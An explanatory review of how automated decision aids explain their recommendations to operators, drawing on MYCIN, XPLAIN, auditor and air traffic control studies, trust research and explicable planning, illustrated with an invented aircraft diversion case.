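# Explaining Automated Decisions to Human Operators

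## What the operator has to decide

Explaining automated decisions to human operators means giving a person enough information about a machine's recommendation to judge whether to follow it. The person may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a doctor or an office worker whose software proposes the next step. Research on the problem began with the medical advice programs of the 1970s, largely stopped for roughly two decades, and resumed in the mid-2010s under the name explainable AI, or XAI. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues credit the name to the makers of a 2004 army training system. That system's explanations were mostly extracts from its log files.

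In an invented case, an airliner has a hydraulic leak that has weakened its brakes and may get worse, so the crew want to land soon. Airport A is 60 nautical miles (12 minutes) away and has a 2,000-metre runway. Airport B is 110 nautical miles (22 minutes) away and has a 3,000-metre runway. The aircraft has fuel for 60 minutes. With its weakened brakes, it needs 1,700 metres to stop on a dry runway and 2,200 metres on a wet one. The last report the crew read, now 40 minutes old, listed A's runway as dry, but rain started there 10 minutes ago. A decision aid on the flight deck, trained on records of past diversions and on simulated flights, has a newer report that includes the rain, and it recommends B. The crew have four minutes to accept or refuse the recommendation before the aircraft must turn towards one of the airports.

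An operator is someone who must accept, change or refuse a system's choice while the work is going on. Here, the operators are the two crew members, not the engineer who built the aid or an investigator who studies the recommendation a year later. The recommendation is a learned decision, one made by a model trained on data or by trial and error, so there is no written rule leading to B that anyone could look up.

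The crew already expect the aid to pick A, because A is nearer, its runway is dry as far as they know, and 2,000 metres is enough. This expectation comes from their mental model, which is their picture of the situation and of how the aid behaves. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more narrowly, for a user's understanding of the AI system, but an operator's expectations also depend on the state of the world.

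Trust is the crew's attitude that the aid will help them reach their goal, a safe landing. Reliance is what they do, in this case whether they turn toward B. Researchers have often treated the two as the same thing. *Trust Us*, which compares the two most cited definitions in work on trust in AI, points out that one treats trust as an attitude and the other as an intention. In the paper's own model, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A crew whose opinion of the aid stays the same could therefore follow its advice on a routine change of route but reject it when the brakes are damaged.

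Risk is only one reason for the gap. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system) (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) reviews earlier research on why people take advice. Some take it to share the blame if things go wrong, and others because they are reluctant to reject help entirely. Neither motive requires much trust. The same review cites experiments in which students kept ignoring a program's good advice, although they could see it outperforming them and had real money at stake. In a six-week field study that Mueller and colleagues summarise, eight office workers saw displays outside four managers' doors that estimated whether each manager was free to talk. Workers who trusted the display relied on it more, but they still relied on their own estimates more than on the display.

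Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two failures of appropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on automation in conditions that break its assumptions, and disuse is rejecting its capabilities. Following a system when it is wrong is also called overreliance. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, the crew could turn toward airport B and radio airport A on the way to check the state of its runway. Jonker, Tielman and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate *trust* in the AI literature. Appropriate reliance is easier to identify, because an observer can compare what the operator did with the correct choice, if somebody knows what that was.

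### Looking reasonable and being correct

A choice looks reasonable when it fits the operator's mental model, but it is correct only when it is the best one available given the facts, including any the operator doesn't know. A lucky outcome doesn't make a choice correct. If an unexpected headwind lets a crew stop in time on a runway that was too short, the crew still made the wrong choice.

The diversion can produce all four combinations if the real state of A's runway and the airport the aid recommends both vary. In all four, the crew believes A's runway is dry.

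Suppose first that no rain has fallen. If the aid recommends A, the advice looks reasonable and is correct, and the crew accept it without much thought. If it recommends B, perhaps because a faulty sensor at A reports rain, the advice looks wrong and is wrong. The crew rightly reject it, because it would keep a leaking aircraft in the air for ten extra minutes with no benefit.

Suppose it rains. The aircraft now needs 2,200 metres at A and has only 2,000, so the aid correctly recommends B. This looks like a mistake to the crew, who are working from an outdated report. If they act on that impression, they fly to A and run off the end of the runway. Now suppose the newer report never reached the aid either. It recommends A, which the crew were going to choose anyway, and the advice looks reasonable to them because it is based on the same outdated report. The agreement feels like confirmation,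 but it is almost no evidence that A is safe.

These two mismatches, the good choice that looks wrong and the bad choice that looks right, make explanation hard. The crew cannot tell them from the harmless cases by first impressions, because B looks wrong and A looks right whether or not it is raining. An explanation helps here only if it includes something that differs between the two situations, which in this example is the state of the runway.

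People in medicine have long complained about good advice that looks wrong. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, chose antibiotics by trying to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible. *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes the explanations that Clancey added to this part of the program. Clancey added them because users could find the program's choices puzzling or hard to accept, and people have trouble weighing so many constraints at once.

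The two mismatches also differ in whether the crew is likely to ask for an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat reviewed earlier studies in *Explanations from intelligent systems* and concluded that one of the main times users want an explanation is when they perceive an anomaly. A recommendation of B is an anomaly for this crew, and they will ask about it if they have time. A recommendation of A, with rain on the runway, looks normal to them, so they have no reason to ask. An explanation that appears only on request may therefore never appear in the more dangerous case.

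### Three things called explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things. A trace lists the steps the system took. For example, the aid read the positions and the runway reports, estimated a stopping distance for each airport, scored both airports and ranked B first. A justification gives reasons from the domain, such as that rain has wetted A's runway, and on a wet runway the aircraft needs 200 metres more than A has. An account of the model's internals describes the model itself, for instance which inputs most affect its output. The strictest version is a formal explanation, which is a proven statement about the output, based on a precise description of the model. All three could be true of one recommendation, but a crew with four minutes would most likely want the justification.

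The difference between a trace and a justification came out of work on expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists. One such program, MYCIN, stored its knowledge as if-then rules. For example, if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and spherical, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that it is *Neisseria*. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group saw that an English translation would be useful to physicians. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

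*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician uses a program to identify the organism causing an infection. At its fifteenth question, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and cites a rule that if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that such an organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the next goal, which is to use the family to identify the organism. The physician can also type HOW to see how the program reached a conclusion. Asked how it established the point about oxygen, the program cites another rule, which gave 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism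 that lives without oxygen. Asked about the gram stain, it replies that the physician typed in the result at question 11. WHY moves up a "history tree" and HOW moves down it. Each node in the tree records a goal, the rules tried for it and whether they succeeded.

These answers were accurate, since the displayed rules were the rules that had run, but they left out a good deal. Clancey describes the omissions in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, having found them when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule base did not include this reason. A physician who did not already know it would learn from WHY that the rule existed, but not whether to believe it. Some steps in a trace had no medical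 reason at all. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often considered one thing before another just because somebody had entered the rules in that order.

Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking by physicians of 15 abilities that a diagnostic program should have. Explaining decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. But better explanations alone would not have brought MYCIN into use on the wards, because the wards had no computer terminals and a consultation took 20 minutes.

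In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) aimed to supply the missing reasons for a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. The older version of the program could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium was above 10. If the user asked why the program needed the calcium level, it displayed that its goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the dose should be reduced temporarily, and Swartout himself had to answer that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He compared such a program to a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

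The reasons were missing because the programmer had used them to write the program but had not recorded them in it. Swartout had a second program, an automatic programmer, write the first one and keep a record of how it did so. It broke the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals, using a store of facts and a store of general methods. One fact was that high calcium and low potassium each make parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the beat. One method was to give less of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens its dangerous effects. The automatic programmer used the facts to find that this method applied to both calcium and potassium, and wrote a check for each. A user who then asked why the program needed the potassium level learned that low potassium and digitalis both make ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous arrhythmia, more likely,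 and that the program would lower the dose for that reason.

XPLAIN's justifications were trustworthy because they reported the reasoning that had produced the code. A learned decision comes with no such record. Training adjusted numbers until the recommendations scored well, and no one reasoned from wet runways to a preference for B. Any justification the crew sees has to come from some other process, and it may be true, persuasive, both or neither. Mueller and colleagues warn that justifications can be deceptive even in expert systems. For example, an assurance that a system draws on the best physicians in the country may persuade people to adopt it, but it doesn't help them learn where the system fails.

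### What persuaded the auditors

The best-known comparison of these kinds of explanation is an experiment with accountants. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system. They compared traces and justifications with a further type, strategy explanations, which describe the overall plan behind the steps. (For the diversion aid, a strategy explanation might be that it first rules out runways that are too short and only then compares distances.)

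Mueller and colleagues describe how Ye and Johnson tested three types of explanation on auditors: traces, justifications and strategy explanations. The case was an audit of a fictitious medical products company, and the experimenters had written the system's text themselves. Each auditor had more than six years' experience and had seen all three types in a practice case. The auditors rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions, could choose one type of explanation to read, and then rated their belief again. Belief went up after explanations, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. The auditors also preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent longer reading them.

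That is reasonable evidence that professionals find domain reasons more convincing than a list of steps, but it has limits as a guide for the crew. The group had only twenty people, and they chose what to read, so those who picked a justification may already have been readier to change their minds. Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, criticize the earlier research more generally for using simulated systems, which mostly offered explanations only after the recommendation.

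A larger difficulty is that the experiment measured belief in the system's conclusions, so a rise in belief counted as a success whether the conclusion was true or false. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to other fields like auditing, where decisions are consequential and hard to verify, so correctness would have been difficult to score. Gönül and colleagues later showed that presentation alone can persuade people. They gave 116 business students the same 30 sets of forecasts and varied only the explanations. Long and confidently worded explanations made the students more willing to accept the forecast ranges, though the forecasts were no better. Testing whether explanations help people catch bad advice requires including wrong recommendations among the right ones.

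In the example of rain at A, the aid still has the old report. It recommends A, giving as its reasons that A is nearer and that its 2,000 metres of runway exceed the 1,700 the aircraft needs. This agrees with what the crew already think, and their belief would probably grow stronger, as the auditors' did. Swartout had hoped that justifications would also show users when a problem was beyond a program's competence. To do that, the justification has to include something the operator can check. If it adds that the runway was dry as of 40 minutes ago, the crew have a reason to call the tower at A.

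## How operators compare a decision with what they would have done

The crew in the diversion example chose A before the aid recommended anything, so they compare its recommendation with a plan they already have. If the aid recommends A, they accept it and turn. If it recommends B, they can accept B anyway, adjust the recommendation (for example by flying towards B on a track that keeps A within reach), ask for a reason, or refuse and fly to A.

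Operators don't always have their own plan before they see the system's advice. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of an air traffic control project called MAHALO, explains that advice gives controllers extra work. A controller normally studies the traffic pattern, speeds and altitudes to work out a solution. When the system gives advice, the controller must also read it and compare it with that solution. The advice can also influence the solution itself. MAHALO's system always proposed turning just one of two aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. A controller who reads the proposal first may never consider turning both.

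### From expectation to response

Lee and See describe three processes through which people come to trust automation. In the analytic process, the crew work out that they need 2,200 metres and A has 2,000. In the analogical process, they put the aid in a familiar category, such as certified flight-deck equipment, and trust it as much as they trust the rest of that category. The affective process is an emotional reaction to whether the system has met their expectations. In Lee and See's model, emotion influences analysis more than analysis influences emotion. B would therefore feel wrong to the crew before they looked for a reason, and that feeling would affect how they read any reason the aid gave. A gap between what operators expect and what automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well.

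How operators respond also depends on how good they think they are. In research that Lee and See review, operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the automation tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to leave control to the machine. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, the experimenters based the automation on the participants' own behaviour, and it performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants had more confidence in themselves. Airline pilots know a great deal about runways, so this crew probably resemble the drivers in the familiar city.

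A crew whose trust in a system is right overall can still trust it at the wrong moment. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between people's trust in a system and its capability, and "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. The diversion aid performs much better with a fresh runway report than with an old one. If the crew's trust reflects only the aid's average performance, they will follow it equally readily in both cases.

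Trust also lags behind events. Lee and See describe a time-series analysis in which a fault's effect on trust is greatest immediately and then fades exponentially. In the simplest case, if a single fault lowers trust by *d*, the drop remaining after time *t* is *d* × e^(−*t*/τ), where the time constant τ measures how slowly trust adjusts. The full time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. A crew with a large τ who saw the aid fail last month may still discount it after engineers have fixed the fault. If they stop using it, they will also have fewer chances to see that it has improved.

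### Mistakes the operator would not have made

Operators also judge a system's past choices against their own abilities. In two experiments, participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it erred only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and the experimenters also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. In both experiments, mistakes on easy trials reduced trust in the aid.

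The participants' reasoning would make sense for a colleague, since someone who overlooks a target in plain view is unlikely to find a hidden one. It is less reliable for a trained model, because the model's errors depend largely on its training data and may not occur in the cases people find difficult.

This crew think A's runway is dry, so B looks to them like a mistake on an easy choice. They could therefore trust the aid less even though its recommendation was correct, and unless they later hear about the rain, they may carry that distrust into the next decision.

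*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) tested whether an explanation could keep people from losing trust in an automated aid after seeing it make errors. In three studies, university students looked at slides of terrain and reported whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

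The explanation restored trust but didn't make it more accurate. Knowing why an aid sometimes errs isn't enough to judge whether it has erred on a particular slide. That knowledge can help when operators can recognise the cases where the aid is likely to err. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault reduces trust more than a large constant one. The diversion crew could use a warning that the aid does badly with old runway reports, but only if the display also showed the report's age.

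### Controllers who received their own solutions

Research on air traffic control has tested this comparison most directly. Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) defines the term as the degree to which automation's behaviour and apparent underlying operations match the human's. Controllers see a proposed turn but have to guess the reasoning behind it, so they can judge only whether the underlying operations appear to match their own.

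A controller's main job is to keep aircraft apart. In the high-altitude airspace that these experiments simulated, two aircraft lose separation when they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. To prevent this, the controller changes the heading, speed or altitude of at least one of them. Several solutions usually work, so the system's advice can easily be sound but differ from the controller's plan.

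The MUFASA project tested whether controllers would accept a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Nobody could build such a machine, so the researchers simulated it with recordings. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first worked through a series of two-minute traffic scenarios manually. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, plus other traffic to distract the controller. The controllers saw each conflict four times but did not recognise the repeats, because the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the exit points.

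In the second stage, the controllers received advice that they believed came from automation. Half of it replayed their own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe. Controllers could accept the advice or do something else. They accepted their own solutions more often, gave them higher agreement ratings and responded to them faster.

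Both kinds of advice worked, so this preference doesn't show that controllers could tell good advice from bad. The preference may still have been reasonable, because controllers have to manage the traffic that results from a solution, and that is probably easier when the solution is familiar. The researchers found it most striking, though, that controllers rejected about 25% of their own solutions.

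### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied three possible reasons why controllers reject automated advice, working with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently on different occasions, they might be prejudiced against advice from a machine, or the display might make the advice hard to understand.

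To test consistency, the researchers gave each controller the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. The number of consistent controllers depended on what counted as the same solution. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. But when the researchers looked only at whether the aircraft the controller moved first went behind or in front of the other, seven controllers consistently sent it behind, four consistently sent it in front, and the remaining three did each twice. One controller's advice could therefore match in its general approach but differ in its details.

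The controllers' own accounts were no better as a guide. In seven controllers' solutions, aircraft A consistently passed behind aircraft B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none chose that solution, and four chose the opposite. What operators would have done, what they did and what they say they would do can all differ.

To test for prejudice against machines, the researchers gave five experienced controllers advice labeled as coming from either a human controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so the effect of the label could not be judged from acceptance. Some admitted in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Although the solutions were identical, the controllers rated those with the human label as slightly safer and slightly more like their own. The sample is too small to be conclusive,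 but the ratings suggest that how closely operators think advice matches their own solution can depend partly on who appears to be giving it.

The nine trainees tested two versions of a diagram that marks which headings and speeds would bring an aircraft into conflict. One showed the options only at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed them at every available speed. The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but said that it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. Which version they used made no difference to how often they accepted advice. They accepted advice that matched their own style in 14 of 18 cases (77.8%) and advice that didn't in 12 of 18 (66.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

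Inconsistency is the most plausible explanation for the rejections in MUFASA, although Westin and colleagues allow that the earlier experiment may have used the wrong definition of a controller's style. In either case, an advisory system that aims to match its operator is trying to match something that changes.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO, which ended in 2022, replaced most of MUFASA's recordings with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part. The researchers found faulty data for two and analysed the other 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

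Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenarios that came up six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. They worked through two of the earlier scenarios nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency. (Transparency is how much of the basis for its choice the system shows the operator.)

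Personal advice imitated the individual controller. For group advice, the researchers trained a neural network on the controllers' combined solutions, with 720 examples for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one. The optimised advice did not use the controllers' solutions. It came from an existing method for keeping aircraft apart, which a program learned to adjust by trial and error to prevent any loss of separation and keep detours short.

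The researchers intended to train a separate network for each controller, but they had too little data and the networks performed badly. They built the personal models by hand instead, from patterns in each controller's six attempts at a conflict. A few controllers solved it almost identically every time. Most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it or how much distance they left between aircraft. The "personal" advice was therefore the researchers' best guess at each controller's preference, and some controllers may not have had a stable one.

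At the lowest level of transparency, the display showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings. The highest level added a written explanation, which included the intended separation (how close the two aircraft would come as they passed). Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse the direction of the turn or change the aircraft's altitude instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice. Controllers then rated how far they agreed with the advice, whether they understood it and whether they would have solved the conflict in the same way.

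The results differed between countries and between scenarios:

| Country | Angle of the conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised highest |
| Italy | 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden | 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group above optimised |

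In the first Italian scenario, controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged and made small adjustments to the other two kinds. On average, they changed the separation by 0.54 nautical miles after optimised advice, compared with 1.62 after personal advice. When the display showed only the heading line, they also rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. Evidently, either the hand-built models left out something about how these controllers worked, or the controllers' preferences changed in the six weeks between the two sessions.

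Personal advice did better in Sweden, where controllers in the 68-degree scenario usually accepted it unchanged and responded to it faster than to group advice. In the 134-degree scenario, controllers often nudged or redirected the optimised advice, and they agreed with it much less than with personal or group advice.

Part of the contrast comes from the optimised advice, which was quite different in the two countries. The Italian version appeared 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees. The Swedish version appeared after more than a minute and a half and left a much wider gap. The researchers had given the learning program different options in the two experiments. "Optimised" therefore meant the best result under a particular set of goals and choices, so controllers who disliked the advice weren't necessarily refusing a better solution.

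MAHALO supports the claim that controllers respond better to advice when it leaves about as much space between aircraft as they would have left. The evidence is how they reacted to more information. MAHALO doesn't support the broader claim that people prefer advice that imitates them.

### When more information lowers acceptance

The researchers expected greater transparency to make controllers more favourable to the advice. They found no significant main effect, and the small differences they saw were in the opposite direction. They then split the controllers in each country into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target.

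When the two distances were close, controllers' responses to the optimised advice generally stayed the same or improved as the display became more informative. When the distances were further apart, responses tended to get worse. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, the median controller in the closer group kept exactly the advised separation, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

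The clearest example is the first Italian scenario, where controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more when the display showed only a heading line. With the diagram and text, they agreed with it less than the other controllers did, although this difference was not significant. A heading line doesn't specify how much space the turn will leave, so controllers who wanted more or less space could easily overlook the mismatch until they read the number in the text.

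This analysis needs some caution because the groups were small, with nine members each in Italy and seven in Sweden, and the researchers formed them after noticing a split in the controllers' separation distances. Seven measures at three levels of transparency in four scenarios allow 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance alone. The pattern is probably real, but no individual result is firmly established.

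The lower acceptance, if it is real, can count as a success for transparency. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should make operators more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice, so it should improve their understanding and let them decide. A display that raised acceptance of all advice, good or bad, would fail at this. In the diversion, showing the age of the runway report would rightly make the crew slower to accept A.

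MAHALO measured whether controllers changed the advice, but didn't establish whether their changes were improvements. Gaps of 7 and 10 nautical miles are both safe. A wider gap gives some margin for surprises but makes the aircraft fly further, and reasonable controllers will weigh these differently. The explanation helped controllers act on their preferences, but this doesn't show that it would help them catch an error.

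*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws practical lessons from MAHALO and a related project. It reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because these didn't match their own strategy. It also concludes that the benefits were greatest when advice closely matched the controller and came with little explanation, and that an effective system doesn't necessarily need to be transparent. That may be good advice for a designer who already knows the system is effective, but the operator has to decide whether it is effective in the case at hand, and familiar advice without reasons is the hardest kind to check. The paper partly addresses this by recommending that a system explain its reasoning when its solution differs from the operator's preference. An error shared by the system and the operator would still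 go unexplained, as it would if explanations were given only on request.

### What agreement is worth

It is reasonable for operators to take agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is correct. Suppose an operator and a system each choose between two options 100 times. The operator is right 80 times and the system 90 times, and their errors are independent. On average, both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2, so they agree 74 times and their shared choice is right in 97% of those cases. In general, if the operator is right with probability *p* and the system with probability *q*, the probability that a shared choice is right is *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

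Yet an operator who accepts advice only when it matches their own choice gains nothing from the system. They always end up with the option they would have chosen anyway, so their score stays at 80. Following the system every time would raise it to 90. To do better than that, the operator has to distinguish the 18 disagreements in which the system is right from the 8 in which it is wrong. Doing so perfectly would raise the score to 98. The operator would still get the last two cases wrong, because the system agrees with them and no mismatch prompts a closer look.

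The results change if the errors overlap. Suppose the scores are the same, but all ten of the system's errors occur in cases that the operator also gets wrong, perhaps because both depend on the same faulty reports. The system and the operator now agree in 90 cases and are right in 80 of them, or 89%. In the ten cases where they disagree, the system is always right, so every refusal is a mistake. The crew and the aid share an error in this way when both rely on the old runway report.

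A model that imitates its operator overlaps with them even more. If it copied the operator perfectly, as MUFASA's recordings were meant to do, it would always agree and would be right exactly as often as the operator, 80 times in 100. The operator would then learn nothing from its agreement, even if it felt reassuring. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that strategic conformance has no bearing on the quality of a decision and can reproduce human errors. Westin also raises the ethical concern that such a system can influence trust and acceptance regardless of how well it performs. A system that matches its operator can't serve as a second opinion, but matching may still be useful when the system is new and people would otherwise ignore it.

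Disagreement becomes harder to interpret when the system is better than the operator. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although professionals would normally have played closer to the edge. Some expert commentators thought it was a mistake, and AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. The move was excellent, and AlphaGo won the game. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo again played moves that baffled the commentators, but these were blunders and it lost.

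The commentators were among the best judges available, but they could not reliably judge a move's quality by how strange it looked. Operators can expect to face this difficulty more often as AI systems improve, because a better system is right in a larger share of its disagreements with them. By 2026, AI systems were outperforming specialists in parts of mathematics and programming.

It helps to know where a disagreement comes from. The crew and the aid disagree about B because they have different information, and one fact about A's runway would settle it. MAHALO's controllers often had the same information as the system but preferred different spacing between aircraft. In those cases, a newer report would not have changed their minds, and they had no error to correct.

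## Meeting the operator's expectation or correcting it

When a system's choice differs from the one the operator expected, its designers can either make the system choose something closer to the expectation or give the operator the information that would change that expectation. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, have formalised both approaches, calling the first explicable planning and the second model reconciliation. Much of the work comes from a group at Arizona State University, whose usual example is a robot with a human supervisor.

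Both methods compare two models. The system's model lists the available actions, with each one's requirements, effects and cost, as well as the starting situation and the goal. The operator's model is a version of this one that may lack some facts and get others wrong. A plan can have the lowest cost in one model and look wasteful or impossible in the other.

In the diversion, suppose the aid gives each airport penalty points for flying time, stopping distance, disruption to passengers and so on, and recommends the airport with fewer points. A costs 47 and B costs 45. The crew don't know that A's runway is wet, which accounts for 4 of A's points, so in their model A costs 43 and B costs 45. (A well-designed aid would rule out a runway that is too short instead of just adding points. An aid trained to get a good total score might not.)

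### Choosing what the operator expects

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) have the system choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_H)

Here, cost(π) is the plan's cost in the system's own model, π_H is the plan the human expects, and dist measures how different the two plans are. The weight α sets how much extra cost the system accepts to bring its plan closer to the expected one. The system chooses only among plans it can carry out, because the plan a human expects is sometimes impossible.

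*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) uses three measures of the distance between two plans. The simplest is 1 minus the number of actions that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the plan for B is to declare an emergency, turn towards B and land at B, and the plan for A is the same with A in place of B. The plans share one action out of five, so the distance between them is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The crew expect the plan for A, so the plan for B is 0.8 from what they expect and the plan for A is 0.

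| Weight α | Total for A | Total for B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 45 | B |
| 1 | 47 | 45.8 | B |
| 2.5 | 47 | 47 | Either |
| 5 | 47 | 49 | A |

Above a weight of 2.5, the aid recommends A. This gives up only 2 points in the aid's scoring, but it sends the crew to a runway that is 200 metres too short. It also replaces a recommendation the crew would have questioned with one they won't. An aid that used this formula would need a firm minimum level of safety for the plans it considers.

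Meeting the operator's expectation can result in a much worse plan, even by the system's own scoring. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, simulated a robot searching a damaged building on behalf of a supervisor whose map was out of date. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5, compared with 16 for the routes that looked best on the supervisor's map.

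Comparing sets of actions also misses their order. A car that changes lanes and then indicates performs the same actions as one that indicates first, so the distance between the two plans is 0, even though the order matters to other drivers. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore add two distances. One compares the situations that the plans pass through, step by step. The other compares causal links, in which one action creates a condition that the next action needs.

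To find out how much each distance matters to people, the researchers asked 20 licensed drivers to judge 40 plans for a simulated self-driving car and mark each action as explicable or not. They then fitted a regression that predicts a plan's score, the share of its actions that made sense, from the three distances. The best version accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. On 13 new problems, ten people gave the explicable plan a higher score than the lowest-cost plan every time. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven problems and the same cost in the other six.

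Zhang and colleagues estimate how far a robot's plan is from what a person expects, without working out the expectation itself. People label each action with the task it seems to serve, and a program learns to predict the labels. An action without a label counts as inexplicable. The researchers tested this on a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same, but the heavy ones took the robot more effort to lift, so its least-effort plan sometimes took more moves than an onlooker would think necessary. Thirteen people watched videos of explicable and least-effort plans for eight towers. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort plans. For how easy the plans were to understand, they rated the explicable ones 9.65 out of 10 and the least-effort ones 6.92.

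These differences are clear, but they concern whether behaviour made sense to onlookers, who did not have to accept or refuse anything. Whether the familiar plan is also the better one depends on whose model is wrong. In the diversion, the crew's model is wrong. In another of Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, it was arguably the robot's. A delivery robot's most efficient plan was to carry drinks and electronic devices on the same tray, and the explicable plan was to make separate trips. Nine people preferred the separate trips, which were less efficient for the robot but couldn't end with a drink spilled on a device. The human model penalised that risk more heavily, so moving towards it compensated for an omission in the robot's model. The distance in the formula is the same whichever model is wrong.

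If a robot repeats the same task many times, its designers can sometimes change the surroundings instead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant robot that can't fit between two tables, although customers expect it to go that way. A pair of barriers would make the longer route the obvious one, but an aircraft's crew can't change their surroundings like this.

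### Correcting the operator's model

Model reconciliation keeps the system's best plan and changes the human's model until the plan is best there too. It comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an earlier paper with the same main title. Let π* be the cheapest plan in the system's model and M_H the human's model. An explanation E is a set of corrections to M_H, each of which adds a fact from the system's model or removes one that the system's model doesn't contain. The explanation is complete if

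C(π*, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

where C(π*, M) is the cost of the plan in model M and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. In other words, once the human accepts the corrections, no other plan looks cheaper. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with as few corrections as possible.

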